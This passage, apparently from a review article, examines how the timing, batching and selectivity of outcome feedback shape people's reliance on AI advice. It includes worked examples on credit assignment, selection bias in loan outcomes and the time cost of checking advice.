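In the next experiment, all 65 students saw the algorithm's scores as well as their own. They requested advice on about half of the hard items, compared with 30% to 40% before. A new bonus that was hard to earn without the algorithm, rather than the scores, may have caused the increase. About half of the students also received a hint to use the algorithm on hard items and, after each block, saw how much better or worse they would have done by always following it on those items. Davis and Kottemann showed their participants a similar comparison. In this experiment, however, the difference was not significant, with students who had the extra information requesting advice on 56% of hard items and the others on 47%. Some students said they wanted to compete against the algorithm.

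*The Confidence Equation*, a summary in the Journal of Management Studies, describes six studies in which people estimated companies' credit ratings over 30 rounds. As they saw how accurate their own estimates and the AI's were, their first estimates moved closer to the AI's and they relied more on its advice, though never completely. Practice alone could have produced some of this change.

Verdicts on single cases increased reliance among Wiczorek and Meyer's students, left delegation unchanged in Fügener and colleagues' experiment, and reduced reliance on the honours rule in the experiment by Arkes and colleagues. Showing the user's and the AI's scores together after each case may add little, since feedback in the speed-dating study increased reliance by a similar amount with and without such scores. The clearest evidence on cumulative comparisons comes from Davis and Kottemann, who found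 that they increased reliance.

That increase was useful because the rule was much better than the people using it. But an overall comparison gives users no reason to override a better adviser in particular cases. Separate scores for different kinds of case can help users decide when to do so. The students in Liang and colleagues' study could see that they beat the algorithm on easy items and lost to it on hard ones. With 40 hard items in each block, the algorithm would outscore students on those items about 94% of the time if they performed at their usual unaided accuracy.

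## Immediate, delayed and summarised feedback

In most experiments so far, people saw the outcome within seconds of deciding. A doctor may instead wait weeks for a biopsy result, read hundreds of other scans in the meantime, and then receive a month's results at once. This delayed feedback combines three changes that can also occur separately: more time passes before the outcome, the user makes other decisions in between, and several outcomes arrive together.

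### Time, other decisions and batches

The main effect of delaying feedback is that users remember the case less well. When users are told that the AI was wrong, they need to remember that the image was blurred to learn that the AI tends to fail on blurred images. Delay does much less harm if they can reopen the image next to the AI's advice.

A late outcome may also relate to advice from a version of the AI that the user no longer has. Suppose an update lowers an AI's accuracy from 95% to 55%, and each outcome arrives forty cases late. A user who follows all the advice will accept about 18 wrong answers before seeing any result from the new version, compared with about two under the old version.

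Decisions made before feedback arrives can make similar cases hard to tell apart. When several decisions contribute to one result, the user also has to work out which decision or adviser caused it, a problem called credit assignment. Suppose a project succeeds only if two AI advisers are both right. One is right 90% of the time and the other 60%, and their errors are independent. A user who always follows both will succeed 54% of the time. The success rate would be the same if the two accuracies were swapped, so this user could watch a thousand projects without learning which adviser is weaker. To find out, the user would have to override one adviser at a time or see some intermediate results.

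The effect of batched feedback depends on what it contains. A list of twenty cases with the outcome of each gives the user the same information as immediate feedback, but later. With only a total, such as "16 out of 20 right", the user can't tell which cases the AI got wrong.

Delaying feedback can also help. *A Predictive Model of Human Trust Evolution Over Time in AI-Based Recommendations* (Fer, Lafond and colleagues, 2025) cites research on education in which delayed feedback improved long-term memory, because learners had time to forget their wrong answers and saw the material again after a gap. This should matter most to people who will need the same facts again, but someone working with an AI usually faces a new case next.

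### Delays of a few seconds

Even very short delays in feedback can affect learning in laboratory studies of category learning, where participants learn by trial and error to sort pictures into groups. In rule-based tasks, they can put the correct rule into words, such as "wide stripes go in group A". In information-integration tasks, the group depends on a combination of features, such as stripe width and tilt, that is hard to describe.

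In *Delayed feedback effects on rule-based and information-integration category learning*, Maddox, Ashby and Bohil (2003) delayed feedback by 2.5, 5 or 10 seconds. The delay had no effect on accuracy in the rule-based task but reduced it in the information-integration task, where people fell back on simple rules. The researchers concluded that people have more than one system for learning categories. In the theory behind this work, one system tests rules held in memory, and another gradually links what people see to a response. The second system needs feedback within a few seconds, before the brain activity from the response fades.

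Later experiments suggest that the harm comes from forgetting the picture, not from the wait itself. *The Effect of Feedback Delay and Feedback Type on Perceptual Category Learning* (Dunn, Newell and Kalish, 2012) compared feedback delays of half a second and five seconds. The longer delay harmed information-integration learning when participants saw another striped patch during the wait. Most of this harm disappeared when they instead saw a fixed cross-hatched pattern, which interferes less with memory for stripes. In *Criterial Noise Effects on Rule-Based Category Learning* (Ell, Ing and Maddox, 2009), delay also harmed rule-based learning, but only when the task placed high demands on working memory.

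In *Deferred feedback sharply dissociates implicit and explicit category learning* (2014), Smith, Boomer and colleagues gave some participants feedback in batches, with correct answers grouped separately from wrong ones, so participants could tell how many pictures they had sorted correctly but not which ones. They still learned a simple rule, but information-integration learning failed.

In *Deferred Feedback Does not Dissociate Implicit and Explicit Category-Learning Systems*, Le Pelley, Newell and Nosofsky (2019) challenged this interpretation. The simple rule used one feature and the information-integration task used two, so the second task may just have been harder to remember. When they tested a rule that used two features, batched feedback harmed learning of that rule too.

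*The effect of deferring feedback on rule-based and information-integration category learning* (Edmunds, Carpenter and colleagues, 2025) replicated both results. Participants sorted 600 pictures and heard either a feedback tone after each one or a group of tones after every six. The table shows accuracy on the last 100 pictures, given as a range where several experiments tested the same task.

| Pictures | What determined the group | Immediate feedback | Batches of six |
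|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangles of dots | One feature | 85% | 84% |
| Rectangles of dots | A rule about two features | 75–76% | 72% |
| Rectangles of dots | Information integration | 82–84% | 70–71% |
| Lines | A rule about two features | 82% | 74% |

The small drop for the two-feature rule with dots was not significant, while the larger drop with lines was. The effect of batches therefore depends on the pictures as well as the rule, and neither side's theory easily explains this. The averages leave out people who had learned nothing by the end. In the experiment with lines, this removed 17 people who received batches and only 3 who received immediate feedback, so batches probably did more harm than the table shows.

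These participants were learning to sort pictures rather than judge an adviser, but recognising an AI's errors is also a sorting task, with the groups "the AI is right" and "the AI is wrong". If the comparison holds, users who see only totals could still test a simple idea, such as that the AI fails on blurred images, though they would struggle to learn a warning sign they cannot describe.

The comparison is weaker in other respects. Participants saw hundreds of examples, and the features predicted the groups almost perfectly, whereas an AI's errors are often rare and hard to predict. Real delays last days or months, far longer than the brain activity in the theory lasts. Unlike the participants, users can also look up old cases.

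### One score for two advisers

In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, Parakh and Feigh (2026) studied credit assignment in a simulated naval battle. Players had five aircraft to defend their own carrier and attack the enemy's. Once a minute, a defence AI and an attack AI each suggested how many aircraft to send, and the player decided. A game lasted up to seven minutes, so a player could receive up to fourteen suggestions before seeing the final score. The analysis covers 26 video game players, who each played six games.

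The timing of defence had the largest effect on scores. Players did best when they sent defenders late and a few at a time, but the defence AI tended to send several as soon as the enemy arrived. The timing of attacks mattered less, but after a bad game, players who kept the same defence often switched from attacking early, as the attack AI recommended, to attacking late.

Parakh and Feigh conclude that players blamed the wrong adviser. They suggest that players took a loss as a sign of too little defence and kept aircraft in reserve, without changing how they defended. They also report that players became more cautious after heavy losses than after big wins (p = 0.043), but the difference was not significant with a milder definition of losing and winning.

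The evidence for misplaced blame is weak. The researchers inferred blame from players' moves and did not analyse the questionnaires in which players described each AI's mistakes. A player could attack later without thinking that the attack AI had been wrong.

The statistical models that compare how often players changed strategy after good and bad games also seem to have a problem. The published coefficients for overall strategy imply about 120 transitions, close to the 130 pairs of consecutive games in the study. The models therefore seem to count players who kept their strategy together with those who changed it. If so, they don't measure switching. By the same calculation, the main analysis of attack timing used only about 27 pairs of games.

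The move towards caution could also be partly a return to players' usual play. Judging by the coefficients, players had used the most aggressive strategy in about a third of the bad games and a seventh of the good ones, and after using it they could only change by becoming more cautious.

The experiment also cannot show that delay caused any of these changes. Every player received the final score at the end, and no group received immediate feedback on each decision for comparison. Players could also see a running score during the game, and the games differed in difficulty and in the quality of the AIs. To test the effect of delay, researchers could tell a randomly chosen group of players after each minute how much damage each of their two decisions had caused or prevented.

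### Late feedback and totals in experiments with AI

No published experiment seems to randomly assign users of AI advice to immediate or delayed feedback, or to feedback on each decision or in total. Researchers who want to imitate slow feedback often give none. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) had participants make eight decisions without learning whether any were correct, because professionals often get no feedback or get it much later. Jones and colleagues also cite delayed outcomes as a reason for withholding feedback in their experiment. But someone who learns a month later that an AI was wrong can still use that knowledge in later decisions, so these experiments only show what happens before feedback arrives.

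Fer and colleagues used delayed feedback. Over five sessions, 53 people looked for soldiers in sets of 30 images, first alone and then with an AI's recommendation, and received feedback the next day. All three groups saw how their score compared with the best and worst participants' scores. One group also saw scores for their own first answers, the AI and their final decisions. Another also saw six of the images with the right answer and an explanation from the AI. The third group received no other feedback.

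Fer and colleagues used these data to predict how much each person would trust the AI. Their main model explained about 70% of the variation in trust. It explained 52% without people's initial trust and 68% without the type of feedback, so initial trust predicted later trust much better than the type of feedback did. Feedback may still have had a substantial effect, because a model can predict well from initial trust even if feedback raises or lowers everyone's trust. They did not report whether any group followed right advice more often than wrong advice.

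An older set of experiments, described in *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001), tested feedback given as error totals at the end of a session. Students looked for a camouflaged soldier in about 200 photographs, each shown for three quarters of a second, and answered before seeing an automated detector's verdict. At the end, some learned how many errors they and the detector had made. All the students then chose whether their rewards would depend on their own answers or the detector's for ten randomly chosen photographs.

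Of the students who had learned that the detector was far better, 81% still chose their own answers. In a related experiment, 67% did so after learning that the detector had made half as many errors as they had. The reward was a 50-cent cafeteria coupon for each correct answer, so a bad choice cost little. A student who was right 80% of the time could expect to lose 50 cents by choosing their own answers over those of a detector that was right 90% of the time.

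Totals can have more influence in other settings. A reported score changed how much Lu and Yin's participants relied on an AI, but they still saw its advice on each new case and could accept some of it. Students in the soldier experiments had to hand over all ten decisions to the detector or none. About a quarter of them explained their choice by saying they trusted the detector less than themselves.

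### What totals show and what they leave out

Showing users only the AI's total score protects them from reacting to bad luck in single cases, as people seem to have done in the speed-dating study by Ahn and colleagues. Suppose a user who is right 70% of the time works with an AI that is right 80% of the time. If the user loses faith in the AI after every error, they will do so after 20% of cases. If they see only totals for batches of twenty cases and lose faith when the AI scores below 70%, they will do so after about 9% of batches.

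But a total reveals very little about when the AI is right. Take again the AI that is right on 95% of clear images and 60% of blurred ones, and a user who sees 100 images, about half of them blurred. With an outcome for each image, the standard error of the estimated difference between the two kinds is

√((0.95 × 0.05 + 0.60 × 0.40) / 50) ≈ 0.08, or 8 points

Now suppose the user sees only a total for every ten images. Batches with more blurred images will tend to have lower totals, so a user who remembers how many were blurred can still estimate the difference. With ten batches, the standard error is about

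√(1.44 / (9 × 2.5)) ≈ 0.25, or 25 points

Here 1.44 is the variance of a batch's total for a given number of blurred images, 2.5 is the variance in the number of blurred images per batch, and 9 is the number of batches minus one. The true difference is 35 points, so even a user who calculates perfectly could easily miss it. A total for ten images gives roughly as much information about this difference as the outcome of one image. If every batch contains exactly five blurred images, a user cannot estimate the difference from the totals at all. Totals are just as good as single outcomes for estimating the AI's overall accuracy.

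Fer and colleagues similarly point out that an AI with a 90% success rate can still fail systematically on one class of cases. For example, in a set of 100 scans, it could miss a rare tumour in all ten scans that show it and get the other 90 right.

Separate totals for clear and blurred images would solve the problem in the example, but someone has to know in advance that blur matters. A list of individual cases lets users look for unexpected signs that the AI is likely to be wrong. If the list shows only some cases, the selection can mislead users. A user who reviews three errors and three successes from an AI that is right 90% of the time could conclude that it is wrong half the time, unless the overall total appears next to the cases.

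### Outcomes that appear only for some decisions

Decision makers never learn the outcomes of some cases. A bank learns whether a borrower repays only if it grants the loan, and a doctor gets biopsy results mainly for scans that looked suspicious. Experiments usually avoid this problem by using cases with known outcomes. For example, Green and Chen's participants judged only defendants whom courts had released.

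Suppose 1,000 people apply for loans. An AI recommends granting 600, and 540 of those applicants would repay. It recommends refusing 400, of whom 240 would default and 160 would repay. The AI is right about 780 applicants, or 78%. A loan officer who always follows the AI sees outcomes only for the 600 granted loans, where it is right 90% of the time, and never finds out that it was wrong about 40% of the applicants it recommended refusing.

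Overriding some refusals gives the officer more outcomes, but these can also mislead. If the officer lends to the 50 rejected applicants who look most promising, perhaps 40 will repay. The AI's refusals would then seem to be wrong 80% of the time, when the true rate is 40%.

The bank could get an accurate estimate by granting loans to a random sample of the applicants the AI would refuse. In a sample of 50, it should expect about 20 to repay and 30 to default, so it would lose money on the defaults to get this information. Random sampling may be unacceptable where a wrong decision could injure someone.

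## What feedback costs in time and effort

A bank that grants loans at random to see who repays loses money when borrowers default. Most feedback is less expensive, but it still takes time and effort. Users have to read it, and they may decide more slowly while they work out what the outcomes mean. They may also find the work more tiring, even if it takes no longer. Someone also has to obtain the true answer. Experiments don't show how much work this takes, because researchers choose cases whose answers they already know.

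Researchers can separate decision time from feedback time by timing each part of a trial. Decision time runs from when the case appears until the user gives a final answer, and feedback time runs from when the outcome appears until the next case. Session length combines the two, so it can increase even when users decide faster. For example, if users spend five seconds on each outcome but decide two seconds faster, each trial takes three seconds longer.

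### Trading effort against accuracy

John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson developed the best-known account of how people choose a way of deciding. It holds that people know several strategies and weigh how accurate each is likely to be against how much effort it takes. In an early version, Johnson and Payne (1984), in *Effort and Accuracy in Choice*, simulated strategies for choosing between gambles. They broke each strategy into elementary steps, such as reading a number, adding it to a total or comparing two options, and used the number of steps as a measure of effort. They measured accuracy partly by how much of the possible improvement over random choice a strategy achieved:

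relative performance = (strategy's expected value − random choice's) / (best possible expected value − random choice's)

The strategy that took the most work multiplied every payoff by its probability. Some shortcuts were nearly as accurate with far fewer steps, but how close they came depended heavily on the gambles offered.

For someone with an AI adviser, the cheap strategy is to accept the advice and the expensive one is to check it. Suppose a check takes 20 seconds, catches half of the AI's errors and never makes the user reject right advice. The value of checking then depends on how accurate the AI is:

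| AI's accuracy | Errors caught in 100 checks | Checking time per error caught |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2.5 | 13 min 20 s |
| 80% | 10 | 3 min 20 s |
| 60% | 20 | 1 min 40 s |

A user may be willing to spend up to five minutes to catch an error. If they expect the AI to be right 80% of the time and learn from feedback that it is right 95% of the time, they should stop checking, which saves 20 seconds per case. If they expect 95% and learn that the true figure is 60%, they should start checking, which adds 20 seconds per case. The account therefore predicts that feedback slows people down when it exposes unexpected errors and speeds them up when it shows that the AI is good. An experiment that averages over both situations could show no effect on time even if every user changed strategy.

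Users who learn when the AI fails can save time without losing much accuracy. The AI in the earlier example is right on 95% of clear images and 60% of blurred ones. If half of 100 images are blurred, checking all 100 takes about 33 minutes and catches 11 errors on average. Checking only the blurred ones takes half as long and catches 10.

Without feedback, users know how much effort each check takes but may never find out what they gained from it. They could easily stop making checks that are worth the effort.

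### Decision times

There is little evidence on these predictions. Berger and colleagues cite a survey of 124 studies of decisions with AI, of which only 6 gave outcome feedback. Studies that do give it often leave time out of their analysis. Wiczorek and Meyer randomly assigned feedback over 200 decisions, but measured choices, trust and confidence, not speed. Parakh and Feigh recorded how long each decision in their naval game took, but based their analysis on moves and scores.

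The clearest timed comparison comes from a study of a design tool rather than AI advice. In *Gamified Informed Decision-Making for Performance-Aware Design by Non-Experts* (2026), people designing an exoskeleton took 5.33 seconds per choice with real-time feedback and 6.01 seconds without it. The difference was statistically significant across 4,292 choices, but the test seems to treat choices by the same person as independent, which would overstate the certainty. People with feedback also tended to speed up over successive designs while the others slowed down, but this difference was not significant (p = 0.08). Real-time feedback can help with the choice in progress, so these results may not apply to feedback given after a decision.

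The length of a conversation with a chatbot is a rough measure of how much people check its answers. Conversations in the first two experiments by Jones and colleagues averaged 6.1 messages with outcome feedback and 5.9 without. The researchers ran these experiments at different times, and the averages combine good and bad assistants, whose opposite effects could have cancelled out. In the experiment without feedback, each additional message was associated with about 15% lower odds of adopting the chatbot's answer. Longer discussion may have exposed weak arguments, or people who already had doubts may have kept asking questions.

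Other experiments vary the quality of the adviser and give everyone the same feedback. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, had 36 students sort shapes into two categories, with feedback after every one of 1,200 trials. The students did some trials alone, some with an aid that was right 82% of the time, and some with an aid that was right 50% of the time. Their correct answers were slower with the poor aid than alone, as the account predicts if they spent time checking its advice. But they were not significantly faster with the good aid than alone. With either aid, they were slower when its advice was wrong, probably because the advice conflicted with what they saw.

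The analysis may have missed some of the speeding up. Four students were wrong more than half the time when the good aid misled them on difficult shapes. Zhang and colleagues took this as a sign that the students weren't engaging with the task, and excluded them. But these students may instead have learned that the aid was good and stopped checking it, as the account predicts.

In a colour task, participants whose assistant started out perfect did worse as it deteriorated, and their accuracy followed the assistant's more closely than it did in the group that started with a poor one. Holland and Neyedli suggest that early success made these participants less critical. Decision times would help to test this, since people who had stopped checking should have answered faster.

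Reported times can leave out some of the time people spend. Marusich and colleagues started timing when the AI's prediction appeared or, for explanations that appeared word by word, when the last word appeared. This is a fair measure of how long people deliberated, but it excludes the wait for the explanation and the time spent on feedback.

### Mental effort

Time is a poor measure of effort. In *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024), one group used an AI designed to help people weigh the evidence for and against each option. This group took longer than people who worked alone or saw only a recommendation, but did not rate the work as more demanding. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* reports that people decided faster with a more reliable adviser, but did not rate their workload differently.

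AI help itself often makes work feel easier. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) found that it reduced mental effort on 17 of 24 tasks. People also expected to take longer with the AI than they did, so asking them about time can't replace measuring it. Strickland and colleagues note that people leave more of the mental work to automation they consider reliable. Feedback could therefore reduce effort when it shows that the AI is reliable and increase effort when it shows otherwise.

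*Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) comes closest to testing whether adding feedback makes work more tiring, but its feedback was about users' own thinking instead of the true answers. People who received this feedback while working with an AI rated their effort 0.31 points lower on a nine-point scale than people who had only the AI. The difference was not significant, but the confidence interval excludes an increase of more than 0.2 points. Outcome feedback could have a different effect, because users have to work out for themselves what each outcome means.

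In their speed-dating study, Ahn and colleagues asked a related question about how easy the AI system was to understand. The average rating was above 4 on a five-point scale in every condition but one. In the first experiment, the group that received both feedback and explanations of individual forecasts gave an average rating slightly below 4. The combination may have been harder to understand, but the second experiment did not show the same drop. These ratings are also only indirect evidence about effort, because a system can be easy to understand and still tiring to use.

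### Measuring time and accuracy together

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) shows how to study speed and reliance in one experiment. Participants chose medicines for sick aliens by applying a list of rules to their symptoms. The best medicine scored 1, a correct but inferior one 0.5, and a wrong one 0. The AI's recommendations would have scored 0.70 on average. In the first experiment, 159 people worked in four five-minute blocks, two of them with countdown timers on the screen.

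| Type of help | Score, no timer | Seconds per case, no timer | Score, timer | Seconds per case, timer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 63 | 0.59 | 41 |
| Advice shown with the case | 0.74 | 48 | 0.72 | 39 |
| Advice shown after a first answer | 0.75 | 65 | 0.75 | 56 |

Without a timer, asking users for a first answer added 17 seconds per case and hardly changed the score. Many feedback experiments include this step to measure what the advice changed, and it may take users more time than the feedback does.

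In a second experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, either with timers throughout or without any. Without timers, answering before seeing the advice no longer made a significant difference to how long people took. With timers, people who saw the advice immediately were faster than those who answered first, but they also followed more of the wrong or inferior advice. Swaroop and colleagues found that people who over-relied more were faster on average, which fits the idea that they saved time by not checking. People who over-relied in the first half of the session tended to do so in the second half too. Participants received feedback only during practice, so we can't tell from this experiment whether seeing outcomes would have changed this habit.

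In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, the same group (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2026) later trained software to choose the type of help for each case and person, optimising for accuracy and learning rather than time. They report that it improved accuracy in two experiments with 316 and 964 people, but improved users' own skills less consistently. People who enjoy thinking were more than twice as likely to request optional AI help as those who don't. If the same is true of feedback, making it optional would save time, but the people who check least might also be the least likely to open it.

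Researchers could test how much time and effort feedback takes by adding it to the design by Swaroop and colleagues. They would randomly assign people to see outcomes or not, vary the AI's accuracy, and measure the time spent on decisions and on feedback separately. A final block of decisions without feedback would show whether any change in speed lasts.

### Obtaining the true answer

Some true answers take almost no extra effort to obtain because an organisation collects them anyway, as a bank does when it records repayments. Others require an expert to examine the case. If many users train on the same cases, one expert's answers can serve them all, which reduces the expert time needed per user.

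Users can also reduce the number of labels they need by requesting them only when they disagree with the AI. The user and AI from the earlier example, who are right 70% and 80% of the time, disagree on 38% of cases, so 60 cases would need about 23 labels. These would be enough to compare the user with the AI. But the AI would be right in only 63% of the labelled cases, and a user who took this for its overall accuracy would trust it too little.

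Labels can also be wrong. Suppose an AI and an expert are each right 95% of the time on a two-option task, and their errors are independent. The AI will match the expert's label in only 90.5% of cases, and half of its apparent errors will be the expert's mistakes. Having several experts label each case would reduce this problem but take more expert time.

### A break-even example

Suppose a user sees the outcomes of 60 cases, and each adds six seconds. That costs six minutes. If the user's accuracy then rises by three percentage points, the next 100 decisions will include three more correct answers, at a cost of two minutes each. In general,

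time per extra correct answer = (n·f + n·L/u + N·s) / (N·g)

Here *n* is the number of cases with feedback, *f* the extra time per case, *L* the time an expert needs per label, and *u* the number of users who share the labels. *N* is the number of later decisions, *s* the change in time per later decision, and *g* the average gain in accuracy. The table changes one or two assumptions at a time.

| Assumption | Time per user | Extra correct answers | Time per extra correct answer |
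|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 6 min | 3 | 2 min |
| Gain falls steadily to zero over 100 decisions | 6 min | 1.5 | 4 min |
| Gain halves every 25 decisions | 6 min | about 1 | about 6 min |
| User decides 2 seconds more slowly afterwards | 9 min 20 s | 3 | 3 min 7 s |
| User decides 2 seconds faster afterwards | 2 min 40 s | 3 | 53 s |
| Expert spends 1 minute per label, for one user | 66 min | 3 | 22 min |
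| Same labels, and gain falls steadily to zero | 66 min | 1.5 | 44 min |
| Same labels shared by 20 users, lasting gain | 9 min | 3 | 3 min |

Small changes in the user's later speed matter because they apply to every decision. If the user became four seconds faster per decision, feedback would save time overall even with no gain in accuracy. The table values an expert's minute the same as a user's, although an expert's time is usually more expensive.

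The size of the gain in accuracy is the least certain part of the calculation. Novices in *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* classified blood cells 2.6 to 3.8 points more accurately in the final test than during their 100 cases with true answers. But they had also practised with an AI in between, and the study had no group without feedback. In Wiczorek and Meyer's experiment, feedback made people with the good aid about five points more accurate, but didn't help people with the poor aid. The feedback there continued throughout, so at six seconds per case it would add ten minutes to every 100 decisions. With the good aid, this is again two minutes per extra correct answer.

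Whether two minutes is worth spending depends on how serious an error would be and what else the user could do with the time. It would be worth it for a medical scan. In the alien task, a user could complete 7.5 more cases in six minutes, at 48 seconds each, and earn about 5.5 points at the average score of 0.74. If more aliens are waiting, a three-point gain (0.03 per decision) would have to last for about 185 decisions to make up for the missed cases.
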